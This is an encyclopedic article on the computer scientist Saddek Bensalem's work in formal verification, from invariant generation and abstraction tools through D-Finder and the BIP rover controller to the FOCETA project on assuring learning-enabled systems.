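# Saddek Bensalem: from program verification to trustworthy autonomous systems

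## Doctorate and early research on abstraction and invariants, 1985 to 2003

Saddek Bensalem is a computer scientist at Verimag, a research laboratory in Grenoble, France, and a professor at the Université Grenoble Alpes. Verimag is associated with the city's universities and the CNRS, the French national research organisation. Bensalem works on formal verification, which means proving mathematically that every possible behaviour of a system satisfies a stated property, whereas testing checks only some of those behaviours. According to his laboratory page, *Saddek Bensalem*, he first studied systems with infinitely many states, moved to testing real-time software in 2003 and later to design methods that make systems correct from the start, and turned in October 2020 to systems that learn from data.

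Bensalem took his doctorate in 1985 at the Institut National Polytechnique de Grenoble. The Mathematics Genealogy Project's entry *Saddek Bensalem* lists the degree as a doctorat de 3ème cycle, a French research doctorate of the period that ranked below the longer doctorat d'État, and Didier Bert as his supervisor. Judging by its title, his thesis, *Algèbre de programmes dans un univers typé* ("Program algebra in a typed universe"), was on the theory of programming languages, a field Bert also worked in. Bert's *Types algébriques et sémantique des langages de programmation* divides the meaning of a language into a fixed part, its control structures, and an extensible part, its data types, so that the rule for assigning a value to an array element follows from the axioms for arrays.

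Bensalem dates his research on verification only from 1990, and it is hard to establish what he did between his thesis and then. He lists no post for 1985 to 1992 and no habilitation, the French qualification for supervising doctoral research. His entry in dblp, the main computer science bibliography, shows no publications between the thesis and a 1992 conference paper.

### Invariants and abstractions in a very small program

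A program with one variable can illustrate the ideas behind the early papers. The variable x starts at 0, and a loop adds 2 to it forever. A state is the values of all of a system's variables at one moment. Here a state is just the value of x, so the program can reach 0, 2, 4 and so on. An invariant is a statement that is true in every state a system can reach, such as "x is not 7" for this program.

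The standard way to prove such a statement is by induction, which means showing that it holds at the start and that no step leads from a state where it holds to one where it fails. "x is never 7" passes the first test but fails the second, because 5 satisfies it and adding 2 to 5 gives 7. The program never reaches 5, but the statement doesn't exclude it. The solution is to prove a stronger statement, "x is even", which holds at 0, remains true when 2 is added, and implies that x is not 7. A statement that passes both tests on its own is called an inductive invariant.

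One mechanical method for finding the stronger statement is to exclude, one at a time, the states that lead to an excluded state. Since 5 leads to 7, the method excludes 5, then 3, which leads to 5, and then 1. If x ranges over the natural numbers, the method stops there, and the remaining set of states is inductive. If x ranges over all the integers, it never stops, because −1 leads to 1, −3 leads to −1, and so on.

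This problem usually arises with infinitely many states, as Bensalem, Graf and Lakhnech explained in *Abstraction as the Key for Invariant Verification* (2003), which brings together a decade of this research. Every true invariant follows from some inductive one, since the set of all reachable states is itself inductive. But this does not show how to find a usable formula, and a failed guess gives little indication of how to improve it. A failed proof also does not show that the property is false.

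The other approach is abstraction, which replaces a system with a smaller model that keeps enough of its behaviour for a property proved on the model to hold of the original. For the program above, a model with two states, "even" and "odd", is enough. The model starts in "even", and adding 2 leaves either state unchanged. Model checking, which automatically explores all states of a model to test whether a property holds, takes very little work here. The model never reaches "odd", so the program never reaches 7.

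The reachable part of the model represents the even numbers, which is the invariant needed for the induction. Bensalem and colleagues observed that any proof by abstraction yields an inductive invariant in this way. Conversely, a two-state model exists for every true invariant, with one state for everything reachable and one for the rest, but writing it down requires already knowing what is reachable. Finding a good abstraction is therefore as hard in theory as finding a good invariant, though they thought the abstraction was often easier to find in practice.

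### Which properties carry over

Bensalem's first papers on verification dealt with when a result about a model also holds for the system. dblp lists a 1992 conference paper, *Property Preserving Simulations*, with Ahmed Bouajjani, Claire Loiseaux and Joseph Sifakis, and a longer 1995 journal article by the same four with Susanne Graf. Sifakis, one of the founders of model checking, published an early method and tool, CESAR, with Jean-Pierre Queille in 1982. He shared the 2007 Turing Award with Edmund Clarke and Allen Emerson for developing model checking. He and Bensalem were still writing together in 2021.

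The condition, called simulation, is that the model can match the system step by step. Each state of the system needs at least one counterpart in the model, and each initial state needs an initial counterpart. If the system can go from s to s′, and a is a counterpart of s, the model must be able to go from a to some counterpart of s′. By induction on the length of a run, every run of the system then has a matching run in the model. So if the model reaches only abstract states that stand for good states, the system reaches only good states.

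Any property that holds for all executions of the model, such as an invariant, therefore also holds for the system. The model may contain executions that the system lacks, so proving that a particular execution exists in the model does not prove that it exists in the system. For every property to carry over in both directions, the model and the system must each match the other's behavior, and such a model is often not much smaller than the system.

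The 1992 and 1995 papers connected two theories, simulation and abstract interpretation. Simulation gave a criterion for a correct model but no way to compute one. Abstract interpretation, which Patrick and Radhia Cousot had introduced in 1977, computed approximations of a program's behaviour, but it worked with abstract properties rather than abstract systems that a model checker could use. Bensalem and his co-authors showed that every simulation relation gives rise to a pair of functions of the kind the Cousots used, one from sets of concrete states to sets of abstract states and one back. The converse also holds, as long as the abstract states come from dividing the concrete ones into separate classes. The 1995 article also gave conditions under which one can build the abstraction of a concurrent system from abstractions of its components.

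In an example from the 2003 paper, readers and writers share some data. A writer may start when nobody is active, a reader may start when no writer is active, and anyone active may stop. The number of readers is unlimited, so the system has infinitely many states and a model checker cannot list them all. To prove that readers and writers are never active together, Bensalem and colleagues kept only two facts about each state: whether there are any readers, and whether there are any writers. That leaves an abstract model with four states (idle, readers only, writers only, both). Starting from idle, the model never reaches "both". Every step of the system has a matching step in the model, so the system never reaches it either.

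The model loses precision in the state "writers only", which doesn't distinguish one writer from several. When a writer stops in that state, the model allows two outcomes, idle or still writing, so it includes a run in which one writer starts and two stop, which cannot happen in reality. The first property can still be proved, but a stronger one, that there is never more than one writer, cannot. Splitting the state into "one writer" and "more than one" fixes this, and only the transitions into and out of the new states need to be rechecked. The stronger property can then be proved on the refined model too.

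### Generating invariants automatically

From 1996 Bensalem's main collaborator was Yassine Lakhnech, then at the Christian-Albrechts-Universität in Kiel, Germany, and by 2003 at Verimag. Lakhnech co-authored all ten publications that dblp lists for Bensalem from 1996 to 2003. Bensalem also worked with SRI International, a research institute in Menlo Park, California, whose computer scientists had built PVS, a program that helps users construct logical proofs and checks them. He spent a sabbatical year there in 1996 and returned for three months in 1997, eight in 1998 and six in 1999. He also spent a month in Kiel in each of those three years. From 1998 to 2000 he was on leave as a researcher at the CNRS, which presumably made the long visits possible.

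The sabbatical led to work directly on the problem of the missing stronger statement. In *Powerful Techniques for the Automatic Generation of Invariants*, Bensalem, Lakhnech and Saidi (1996) derived invariants from the text of the program. Suppose a program reaches some point d only by assigning y + 1 to x. The assignment does not change y, so x = y + 1 must hold at d. If several assignments lead to d, at least one of the corresponding equations holds there. These statements need no separate proof, because the way the tool derives them guarantees that they are true.

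This simple rule gives weak invariants for loops. Suppose one step enters d after setting x to 2, and a loop returns to d after setting y to 1. The rule gives "x is 2 or y is 1", which is correct but weaker than necessary. Since the loop never changes x, x is always 2 at d, and a refined rule detects this by checking which variables the loop can change. In a parallel program, it must also check that no other process writes to x. Other techniques carry a known fact from one point of the program to the next, as long as the steps between do not change its variables, and combine facts about separate processes into an invariant of the whole network.

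The 1996 paper also improved the recipe that excluded 5, 3 and 1 above. Each round of that recipe adds conditions to the statement under proof, and after a few rounds the formula can become unmanageable. Bensalem, Lakhnech and Saidi added only the fragments that the prover had been unable to prove. The result is logically the same, but the tool computes less and doesn't repeat finished proofs, and the formula grows more slowly.

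They tested the techniques on mutual-exclusion algorithms, which keep two processes from using the same resource at once. They singled out Leslie Lamport's bakery algorithm, in which each process takes a numbered ticket and the lowest number goes first. Ticket numbers can grow without limit, so the algorithm has infinitely many states and plain model checking cannot verify it. The techniques generated an invariant strong enough to prove the required property.

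They would do less well on the program that adds 2. The assignment x := x + 2 has x on both sides, so it yields no equation about x that holds afterward, and the rule for assignments does not find "x is even". Because of gaps like this, the tool let its user intervene. It first tried to prove the property by plain induction, then tried again with the generated invariants as extra assumptions. If that also failed, the user chose between another round of strengthening and guiding the proof by hand.

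Bensalem and Lakhnech published a journal version of the techniques in 1999 and a paper on non-linear invariants, with three further co-authors, in 2000. By 2003, Bensalem and colleagues had concluded that general techniques for generating and strengthening invariants "seem to give limited results", except when the system is fairly simple or the property is already close to inductive. In the later paper *Compositional Verification for Component-based Systems and Application*, Bensalem, Bozga and colleagues derived invariants from the way a system's components interact.

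### InVeSt

Bensalem and Lakhnech combined both lines of work in InVeSt, a tool they built with Sam Owre, one of the developers of PVS at SRI. The three presented it in the 1998 paper *InVeSt*, after visits to California that the US National Science Foundation funded. InVeSt could prove a property by induction, using the generated invariants as support. It could also compute a finite abstraction of an infinite-state program and pass it to a model checker, either SMV or the one inside PVS.

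Earlier methods left much of the second job to the user, who had to write the abstract system by hand and then show that it was an abstraction, or at least supply an abstract version of every basic operation. InVeSt needed only the program and an abstraction function, which assigns each concrete state to an abstract one. For the program that adds 2, the function would be parity.

The computation begins with the most permissive model, in which every abstract state leads to every abstract state. This model is a correct abstraction of any program but proves nothing of interest. For each command of the program and each pair of abstract states, the tool then uses PVS to try to prove that the command never leads from a concrete state in the first class to one in the second. If the proof succeeds, the tool deletes that transition. Otherwise the transition stays, and the model may be coarser than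 necessary but is still correct. In the parity example, simple arithmetic eliminates the two of the four possible transitions that change parity, leaving the two-state model.

Checking every pair of abstract states takes far too many proofs. With n yes-or-no variables in the abstract model, each command requires 2²ⁿ proofs, or 4,096 when n is 6. Bensalem, Lakhnech and Owre therefore divided the abstract variables into groups and worked out each command's effect on each group separately. With two groups of three variables, each command requires 64 proofs per group, or 128 in all. But variables in different groups may depend on each other, and a model that ignores this dependence can contain transitions that an exact model would not.

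Often an invariant of the original program captures most of these dependences, and the tool's method can use it while building the model. The supporting theorem relaxes the matching condition so that the model has to match only steps that start in states satisfying an assumption, provided that the result proved on the model implies that assumption. This is sound, although it looks circular, because a run that violated the assumption would need a first step out of the permitted states. That step would start in a permitted state, so the model would match it and the proved result would rule it out.

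InVeSt also worked component by component. In 1997, Graf and Hassen Saidi had shown how to build a single graph of abstract states from conditions chosen by the user, using PVS for the proofs. InVeSt instead produced a separate abstract program for each program in a parallel system, and each abstract transition corresponded to a recognisable step of the original. Users could then apply a further abstraction, or any of the standard techniques for handling models with too many states, and trace an error in the model back to the program line that caused it.

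Bensalem and colleagues gave no timings in their six-page description of InVeSt and named no system that they had verified with it. They concluded from their examples that a high level of automation depends on a prover that combines automatic decision procedures with interactive proof. InVeSt used PVS only to settle individual formulas and did everything else outside it, because general-purpose provers are slow at handling whole verification problems.

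The user still had to choose the abstraction function, and after a poor choice a check could fail for unclear reasons. Verimag's page on InVeSt describes a second module, the Counter Example Analyzer, for interpreting these failures. When the model checker finds a run of the model that breaks the property, the analyser has to determine whether the program has a real error, the abstraction function is too coarse, or the model has extra transitions. Extra transitions arise because no prover can settle every formula about an infinite system.

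The group then studied other kinds of systems with infinitely many states. In *Verification of Infinite-State Systems* (1999), Abdulla, Annichini, Bensalem and colleagues extended InVeSt to programs that exchange messages through queues of unlimited length. Bensalem did this work while visiting SRI. In 2000 and 2001, he and Lakhnech published with Kai Baukus and Karsten Stahl on networks with no fixed limit on the number of processes.

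Also in 2001, Lakhnech, Bensalem, Owre and Sergey Berezin used the failed checks to improve the abstraction automatically. They worked backwards from the error and treated the repeated passes of a loop as one step, whereas Clarke's group, which was developing a similar idea at the time, analysed the offending run forwards from its start. In the small program with x ranging over the integers, working backwards excludes every odd number up to 7 at once, instead of excluding 5, 3, 1, −1 and so on one at a time without end. Lakhnech and colleagues reported that, in many cases, their method made a refinement in one step that the other could not complete in any finite number of steps. Their method did not cover liveness properties, which require that something desirable eventually happens.

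## Building systems from verified components, 2003 to 2020

InVeSt and the work that followed it analysed programs without running them, but by 2002 Bensalem was also studying programs as they ran. He spent three months of 2003 at NASA's Ames Research Center in California, and until 2007 his subjects included real-time Java programs and runtime verification (checking a program as it executes).

### Finding possible deadlocks from one run

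Bensalem worked with the computer scientist Klaus Havelund on deadlocks, states in which no part of a system can proceed. The two wrote an internal Ames report on the subject in October 2002, before Bensalem's stay there. In a program with several threads, which are parts that run at the same time, locks usually cause deadlocks. A thread takes a lock to keep other threads away from some data. Suppose one thread takes lock A and then lock B, while another takes B and then A. If each gets its first lock before either gets its second, both wait forever. Testing may never show this, because in most runs one thread finishes with both locks before the other starts.

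The method needs only one of these harmless runs. An instrumented version of the program records every lock that a thread takes or releases, and the analysis draws an arrow from A to B whenever a thread takes B while holding A. In the example, arrows run both ways between A and B, and this cycle indicates a possible deadlock even though none occurred. Examining one run takes far less computation than exploring all of them, so the method can handle much larger programs than model checking can. But it can't find a deadlock in code that the run never reached.

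Havelund's earlier algorithm, GoodLock, handled only two threads, and it raised false alarms. Bensalem and Havelund, in *Dynamic Deadlock Analysis of Multi-threaded Programs* (2005), extended it to any number of threads, reduced the false alarms and applied the result to three case studies. Another group had made a similar extension independently, and the two groups later published together. Agarwal, Bensalem and colleagues, in *Detection of Deadlock Potentials in Multi-Threaded Programs* (2010), dealt with three sources of false alarms:

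- A single thread may take A then B, and later B then A, but it cannot block itself this way.
- Both threads may first take a third lock, so that only one of them can be handling A and B at any time.
- The two pieces of code may be unable to run at the same time, for example because one thread starts only after the other has ended.

They also merged the graphs from several runs, which reveals cycles that no single run contains. A cycle that passes all these filters is only a warning, since other features of the program may prevent the deadlock.

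### BIP and correctness by construction

This analysis helps once a program exists, but the Rigorous System Design team, which Bensalem led at Verimag from 2008 to 2020, wanted to prevent such errors during design. The team based its work on BIP (Behaviour, Interaction, Priority), Verimag's framework for building systems from components. Ananda Basu, Marius Bozga and Joseph Sifakis had described BIP in a 2006 paper, and Bensalem contributed mainly to its verification methods and applications.

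The bottom layer of a BIP model is the behaviour of each component. A component has control locations, variables, and transitions between the locations. Each transition has a port, through which other components can take part in it, and may have a condition and a computation. A simple buffer, for instance, might have the locations "empty" and "full". It moves to "full" through the port "in", provided its input is positive, and returns to "empty" through the port "out".

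Connectors form the second layer and determine which ports act together. In a rendezvous, all the connected ports act at once or none does. In a broadcast, one port starts the interaction and any others that are ready join in. The top layer consists of priority rules, which choose between interactions that are possible at the same moment. In a robot, for example, aborting an activity can take priority over starting the activity's next step.

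BIP's tools turn the model into C++ code, which runs under a program called the engine. In each cycle, the components report to the engine which transitions they can make. The engine computes which interactions are possible, discards those with lower priority, carries out one of the rest and lets the components involved do their computations. The model that the team verifies therefore also controls the running system.

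"Correct by construction" design depends on this arrangement. If a designer writes a rule as a connector, the system cannot break it, because the engine carries out only what the connectors allow. The components also keep their proven properties when a designer joins them. Bensalem, de Silva and colleagues (2013) explained in *A Verifiable and Correct-by-Construction Controller for Robot Functional Levels* that stronger interactions between components do not violate safety properties already established for them, as long as the result has no deadlock. Deadlock was therefore the main thing left to check, since each new constraint removes some possible steps and a system with none left stops.

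### D-Finder

Model checking can find deadlocks, but each added component multiplies the number of states. A hundred components with ten states each have up to 10¹⁰⁰ combinations. D-Finder, which Bensalem developed with Bozga, Thanh-Hung Nguyen and Sifakis, avoids exploring these combinations by computing invariants for the components and for their interactions. It then describes the deadlock states and checks whether any of them satisfies all the invariants.

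In their 2008 paper, Bensalem and colleagues used the example of a reactor tank with two control rods. The temperature rises by 1 degree per second until it reaches 1,000, when the controller must use a rod to bring it down to 100 at 2 degrees per second. After use, a rod must rest for 3,600 seconds. If the temperature reaches 1,000 and neither rod is ready, the plant must shut down, which the model represents as a deadlock. The model's three components are a controller, which is either heating or cooling, and two rods, each either resting or in use. To change state, the controller must interact with a rod, which goes into use when cooling starts and to rest when heating resumes.

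**Component invariants.** D-Finder first assumes that a component could be in any state. Each round then keeps only the starting states and those reachable in one step from the previous round's set. D-Finder can stop after any round, because each result is a true invariant, but it usually continues until the invariant shows that the component cannot deadlock on its own. The controller's invariant is that the temperature stays between 100 and 1,000, and each rod's is that a rod in use has rested for at least 3,600 seconds.

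**Interaction invariants.** D-Finder next looks for traps, which are sets of component states such that any interaction taking a component out of the set also brings one into it. If a component starts in a trap, at least one component will always be in it. In the reactor, "rod 1 resting", "rod 2 resting" and "controller cooling" form a trap. A rod stops resting only when the controller starts cooling, and the controller stops cooling only when a rod starts resting. Both rods rest at the start, so at least one of the three statements is always true. Similarly, at any time, a rod is in use or the controller is heating.

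If a component's variables have too many possible values, D-Finder first builds a finite abstraction of the component with the method from InVeSt. Finding every trap is computationally hard, so the tool may miss some. This can cause extra false alarms but cannot make the tool overlook a deadlock.

To describe the deadlock states, D-Finder computes the condition under which each interaction cannot happen and combines these conditions. The reactor is stuck if it is heating at 1,000 degrees with no rod ready, or cooling at 100 degrees with no rod in use.

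A solver called Yices then searches for a deadlocked state that satisfies all the invariants. With the component invariants alone, five families of possible deadlocks remained in the reactor. The interaction invariants eliminated two of them, one in which the controller cools while both rods rest and one in which it heats while both are in use.

Of the three that remained, one is real: the plant reaches a state in which the temperature is at 1,000 and both rods are resting but not ready. The first rod goes into use after 900 seconds and returns to rest at 1,350, and the second goes into use at 2,250 and returns at 2,700. At 3,600 seconds the temperature is back at 1,000, but the first rod has rested for only 2,250 seconds and the second for only 900, so the plant shuts down.

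The other two are false alarms, in which the controller is heating while one rod is still in use. The statement "rod 1 is resting or the controller is cooling" would exclude one of them, and it is true in every state the reactor can reach. But it does not correspond to a trap, because the controller can also stop cooling by sending rod 2 to rest. That would make the statement false only if both rods were in use. This never happens, but the search for traps cannot use that fact because it examines each interaction separately.

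D-Finder can report deadlocks that aren't real, because its invariants may allow states that the system never reaches. If it finds no deadlock, there is none. Bensalem and colleagues had two ways to rule out false alarms. The first was to compute stronger component invariants, which they proved lead to stronger interaction invariants. The second was to explore the model's states to see whether the suspected deadlock could be reached. They dismissed the two false alarms in the reactor this way, using a version of the model without variables. Exploration can take a lot of computation, and if neither method settles the matter, the user is left with a list of possible deadlocks. D-Finder also looks only for states in which the whole system is stuck, not those in which a few components block each other while others continue.

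Bensalem, Bozga and colleagues (2009), in *D-Finder*, reported results for much larger systems than the 2008 paper had. The table gives examples from both.

| System | Year | Components | Time | Possible deadlocks left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reactor, 2 rods | 2008 | 3 | 3 s | 3 |
| Reactor, 4 rods | 2008 | 5 | 1 min 5 s | 15 |
| Automated transport, 8 cars and 16 calling units | 2008 | 25 | 22 min 2 s | 0 |
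| Readers and writer, 130 readers | 2008 | 132 | 29 min 13 s | 0 |
| Automated transport, 60 cars and 625 calling units | 2009 | 686 | 25 min 29 s | 0 |
| Petrol station, 300 pumps and 3,000 customers | 2009 | 3,301 | 33 min 2 s | 0 |
| Readers and writer, 10,000 readers | 2009 | 10,002 | 36 min 10 s | 0 |
| Dining philosophers, 3,001 philosophers | 2009 | 6,001 | 54 min 34 s | 1 |

The dining philosophers are a standard test problem in which people around a table share forks and each needs two to eat. On a computer with 1 GB of memory, the model checker Spin ran out of memory at 17 philosophers and NuSMV at 150, while D-Finder handled about 3,000. But Spin and NuSMV solve a harder problem, since they explore the states exactly and can check many other properties. The largest examples also consist of many copies of a few simple components. The reactor with four rods has only five components,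 but each has a numerical variable, and D-Finder's analysis left 15 possible deadlocks.

The transport system, Utopar, was an industrial case study from a European project. Bensalem and colleagues simplified it, leaving out the data its components exchange and the physical motion of the cars. The absence of deadlocks therefore concerns how the components coordinate and gives little information about how the cars drive.

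Bensalem, Bozga, Axel Legay and others then made the method incremental. In *Incremental Component-based Construction and Verification using Invariants* (2010), the tool computes invariants while the designer assembles the system, and reuses those of the parts already built. D-Finder 2 followed in 2011. Bensalem later extended the method to timed systems. *Compositional Verification of Timed Systems* (2014) adds auxiliary clocks to the model, and the tool uses them to derive invariants about how the timing of one component limits that of another.

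### The rover Dala

The team's main application was Dala, a four-wheeled rover at LAAS, a CNRS laboratory in Toulouse, where Bensalem worked with Félix Ingrand. LAAS used the rover for Mars exploration scenarios. Its lower software layer consisted of modules for tasks such as scanning with a laser, mapping obstacles, steering and turning the wheels. Programmers built these modules with GenoM, a LAAS tool. A higher layer chose what to do and sent requests to the modules. Mistakes in this layer could lead to dangerous requests, such as telling the rover to drive before anyone had set a speed.

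In the first study, *Incremental Component-Based Construction and Verification of a Robotic System* (2008), Basu, Gallien and colleagues modelled one navigation module in BIP and used a model checker to prove that the rover never starts towards a goal before the command that sets its speed has finished. To check timing, they added an observer, a component that counts clock ticks and enters an error state if the module's services exceed their time slot. They also searched for deadlocks and found one potential deadlock, which turned out to be unreachable.

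In the 2013 paper, Bensalem and colleagues described a tool that automatically translates GenoM modules into BIP. They converted all of Dala's modules except the one that manages the rover's position, and ran the resulting model on the real robot in place of the original lower layer. In their scenario, the rover warms up, drives to a series of places, photographs them, stops for interesting red rocks along the way and sends its pictures to an orbiter. They simulated the battery, the heating and the link to the orbiter.

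They wrote the safety rules as connectors, usually in pairs. One connector lets a request through if a condition holds, and the other rejects it with an error message if the condition fails. The controller blocks movement while the rover's high-resolution camera is taking a picture, and rejects a request for power that would overload the supply. It stops the rover if a request to contact the orbiter arrives while the rover is moving, or if the steering module has not updated its speed command for more than ten clock ticks. BIP used a single model with a single state, whereas an earlier LAAS controller that filtered requests from the higher layer kept its own record of the robot's state, which could differ from GenoM's.

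D-Finder found deadlocks that the designers had not noticed. One was in the navigation module, whose timers all had to tick together. The part that receives requests had cancelled a drive command and was waiting to start the stop command, but other services that had already begun prevented it. Its timer waited for it, a second timer waited for the first, and the scheduler that could have ended the deadlock waited for the second timer. The team fixed this by letting the other timers tick without the first one when it was not ready.

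The other deadlock came from a safety rule that would have frozen the robot. To avoid steering by old data, the navigation module could not read obstacle data that was five or more time units old. When the data reached that age, the module stopped, and so did its timer. Because the timers of all modules were linked, the mapping module, which had to supply new data, stopped too.

Both faults were in the BIP model, one in how it linked the timers and the other in a rule the team had added, so they are not evidence of errors in Dala's original software. They do show that designers who add safety rules need a tool like D-Finder. D-Finder also proved that the timers of the laser, mapping and navigation modules could not deadlock with one another, and neither could those of the navigation and wheel modules. The guarantees did not cover the C and C++ code inside the components, which the team left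 to other methods. The model, run with the engine, was slower than the original software but still practical on the robot.

The European Space Agency and a French aerospace research foundation, the Fondation de Recherche pour l'Aéronautique et l'Espace, helped pay for this work. Bensalem led the Grenoble university's part in the foundation's project, MARAE, which ran from 2008 to 2010. He also won one of the foundation's three prizes for the best scientific publication from its research programmes. The heads of the aerospace companies EADS, Safran and Thales presented the prizes. Verimag's *Best scientific publication prize for Saddek Bensalem* doesn't give the award's date or the publication's title. It links to a university announcement whose web address appears to contain a timestamp from late May 2010, so the award probably dates from that month.

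According to the project's own assessment in *MARAE robust architecture and method for autonomy in space*, space programmes could not yet use the method directly. The generated code and supporting tools still had to be qualified, the code's real-time performance had to improve, and the tools had to become easier to use.

Bensalem and Ingrand continued to work together. Both co-authored *A Verifiable and Correct-by-Construction Controller for Robots in Human Environments* (2015), which concerns robots that work near people, such as a hospital robot that must not move too fast while someone is leaning on it. In 2020 they published with Mohammed Foughali and Jacques Combaz on checking a robot's timing while it runs.

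### European projects and visits abroad

Before FOCETA, Bensalem took part in about twenty European projects, including those of the European Space Agency. Bensalem's list of these projects does not name their coordinators, so it does not show whether Bensalem coordinated any of them.

In space robotics, ESROCOS aimed to provide an open-source framework for developing robots' flight software. ADE, which began in 2019, aimed to let a planetary rover make its own decisions on very long drives. That year, Bensalem and Iulia Dragomir published a method for using BIP to design the part of a system that detects faults and recovers from them.

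The security projects included D-MILS and the later CITADEL (2016 to 2019). Both concerned MILS, an approach that separates parts of a system with different security requirements. CITADEL worked on systems that can change during operation and on how to certify them for critical infrastructure. BRAIN-IoT (2018 to 2021) developed tools for making different kinds of connected devices work together. Bensalem and his co-authors later used warehouse robots as a case study for the project.

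He was on leave at the CEA, the French atomic energy commission, from 2012 to 2014. He spent a month at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory each year from 2013 to 2015, then four months at NIST, the US standards institute, in 2016 and three in 2017.

The team's methods also came to depend less on complete proofs. From 2010, Bensalem and Legay published on statistical model checking, which runs many random simulations of a model to estimate how likely a property is to hold. This gives a bound on the error rate that holds with a stated level of confidence. Verimag's *Rigorous System Design* lists several papers on SBIP, the version of BIP for statistical model checking. From 2011, Bensalem worked with Yliès Falcone on runtime monitors for BIP systems, which are programs that observe a system in operation and warn of unsafe behaviour. The two later worked on monitors for neural networks.

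Bensalem published his first papers involving deep learning in 2019 and 2020, with Doron Peled, Simon Iosti and others. They were about using neural networks to control a system whose environment is a black box, meaning that the designer has no model of how the environment works.

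## FOCETA and the search for guarantees about machine learning, 2020 to 2023

In October 2020 Bensalem started a research project on learning-enabled systems, in which some components, such as perception, are trained on data instead of programmed. Methods like D-Finder can check the programmed parts of such a system, but not the trained ones.

### Why the earlier methods fail on trained components

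D-Finder could analyse the reactor because the reactor's model listed every step a rod or the controller could take. Nobody can write such a list for a neural network that recognises pedestrians. The network consists of layers of simple units called neurons, each computing a number from the numbers in the previous layer. Training adjusts the constants in these calculations until the outputs fit a set of labelled examples. In *Formal Specification for Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues (2022) pointed out that treating the values of all the neurons as the network's state would produce an astronomical number of states, and that no known rule connects a state with the answer "pedestrian".

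They therefore specified only the network's output. They typically required that whenever a pedestrian stands within a certain distance of the car, the detector report a pedestrian at almost the same position. Another formula allows the detector to miss an occasional video frame, as long as it was right in the frames just before. A simulator can check these requirements because it has every pedestrian's true position, which isn't available on the road.

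Network size is another obstacle. Some tools translate a network into constraints and use a solver to check whether a property holds, which works only for small networks. Others compute bounds on the output and can handle up to about 10,000 neurons, according to *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* (Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues, 2023). The networks in real systems have millions. Most of these tools also check only whether small changes to a given input can change the network's answer.

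Finally, the rods in the reactor interact only with the controller, whereas a car in a city may encounter almost anything. The car can cause an accident even when every part works as designed, because the designers did not foresee a situation or because its perception is not good enough to handle one. Engineers often discover such behaviour only after the system is in operation.

### The FOCETA project

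Bensalem's group worked on these problems in FOCETA (Foundations for Continuous Engineering of Trustworthy Autonomy), a project funded by the European Union's Horizon 2020 programme. SWForum's *Continuous engineering for new-era, complex smart robotics* gives its planned dates as 1 October 2020 to 30 September 2023. The last official reporting period ended a month later, and the partners presented their results to the European Commission and outside experts in Grenoble on 11 October.

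fortiss' *Continuous engineering for a new generation of intelligent technologies* lists the partners. They were the Université Grenoble Alpes, fortiss itself (a German research institute), the Austrian Institute of Technology, the universities of Liverpool, Thessaloniki and Bar-Ilan, Graz University of Technology, and the companies DENSO, Intel, Siemens, RGB Medical Devices and L-UP.

Bensalem was very probably FOCETA's principal investigator. He describes the project he created in October 2020 in almost the same words as FOCETA's official objective, and he is the first author of its overview paper, *Continuous Engineering for Trustworthy Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (2024). The project's entry in CORDIS, the European Commission's research database, *Continuous engineering for new-era, complex smart robotics*, places the coordinator in Grenoble. The University of Liverpool's *Foundations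 For Continuous Engineering Of Trustworthy Autonomy (at Liverpool)* places the principal investigator at Verimag. Neither page names the person.

Two of his main co-authors on machine learning also came from FOCETA's partners. Xiaowei Huang, who works on testing and verifying neural networks, led Liverpool's part. Chih-Hong Cheng did most of his work on the 2022 specification paper while at DENSO, a car-parts supplier, and was at the Technical University of Munich by the 2023 paper. He had already published a method for monitoring neurons in 2019.

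FOCETA developed one design flow for building a learned component and another for integrating it into a system. In the component flow, engineers prepare the data, train the network and then look for faults. They search for inputs on which the network decides wrongly, and they check whether the reasons for its decisions would make sense to a person. Engineers need to explain the wrong decisions, and odd explanations suggest new inputs to try. They attempt formal verification only when neither search finds anything more. They use any faults they find to create new training data or change the training. After deployment, they use recorded data to estimate how likely the component is to run without failure for a given period, such as the next hour.

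The integration flow combines the network with conventionally engineered components. Engineers first test the whole system in simulation, where they can produce fog, snow and crashes without endangering anyone. Bensalem and his co-authors warned in the 2023 paper that a photorealistic image is not necessarily realistic, so engineers must also show that results from the simulator carry over to the road.

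During operation, runtime monitors observe individual components and the whole system. If a detector mislabels an object but the car would act the same way regardless, the system can ignore the mistake. In a more serious case, it can switch to a simpler controller. The designers can also add the new situation to the training data, using what happens in operation to revise the design. FOCETA aimed to let them make such updates without verifying the whole system again each time.

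### The valet-parking demonstration

The overview paper applies this approach to three systems from the car industry and medicine. The medical system is a controller that infuses an anaesthetic. Its requirements are easier to write down than a pedestrian detector's because they refer to a number, the drug's concentration. The controller should inject more if the concentration is below the range for the required depth of sedation, and none if it is above.

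*Simulation-based Safety Assurance for an AVP System incorporating Learning-Enabled Components* (Esen and Liao, 2023) describes DENSO's demonstration, a car that parks itself after the driver gets out at the entrance. This is a favourable case for automation because the car drives at no more than 2.8 metres per second and can make itself safe by stopping. In the paper's scenario, two pedestrians walk out from between parked cars. The nearer one may hide the other, who then steps in front of the car. The car must never hit a pedestrian while moving.

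Esen and Liao used a simulator because testing on real roads was impractical. They cite an estimate that a highly automated car would have to drive at least 6.62 billion kilometres to demonstrate its safety. They combined the simulator with a search tool from fortiss that varies a scenario, scores how close each version comes to an accident and develops the most dangerous versions further.

They also changed how the detector learns. A detector marks each pedestrian with a box, and standard training rewards it for closely matching the true box. For safety, a box that cuts off part of a person is worse than one that is slightly too large. Esen and Liao therefore used a measure that includes how much of the true box the predicted one covers. After ten passes through the training data, the detector made about as many accurate predictions as one trained in the standard way, and far fewer unsafe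 ones.

A runtime monitor called FuzzOD compared the detector's output with a separate estimate of depth and motion in the scene, and raised the risk level when the two disagreed. Esen and Liao tested it by placing animals in the car park. The training data contained no animals, and the detector usually failed to recognise them. FuzzOD raised the risk level and alerted the Safety Shield, a component designed to stop the car. The designers could then add pictures of animals to the training data and retrain the detector.

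The test shows that the loop can work in a simulator, on an example its designers chose. Esen and Liao gave no rates of missed objects or false alarms for FuzzOD. They said the method makes retraining with animals possible, but gave no results from a retrained detector. The official final report, CORDIS's *Periodic Reporting for period 2*, states that FOCETA significantly reduces the time needed to design and verify such systems, but gives no measurements. It also reports 58 open-access papers and a contribution from the parking demonstration to ISO PAS 8800, a standard on the safety of AI in road vehicles.

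### How box monitors work

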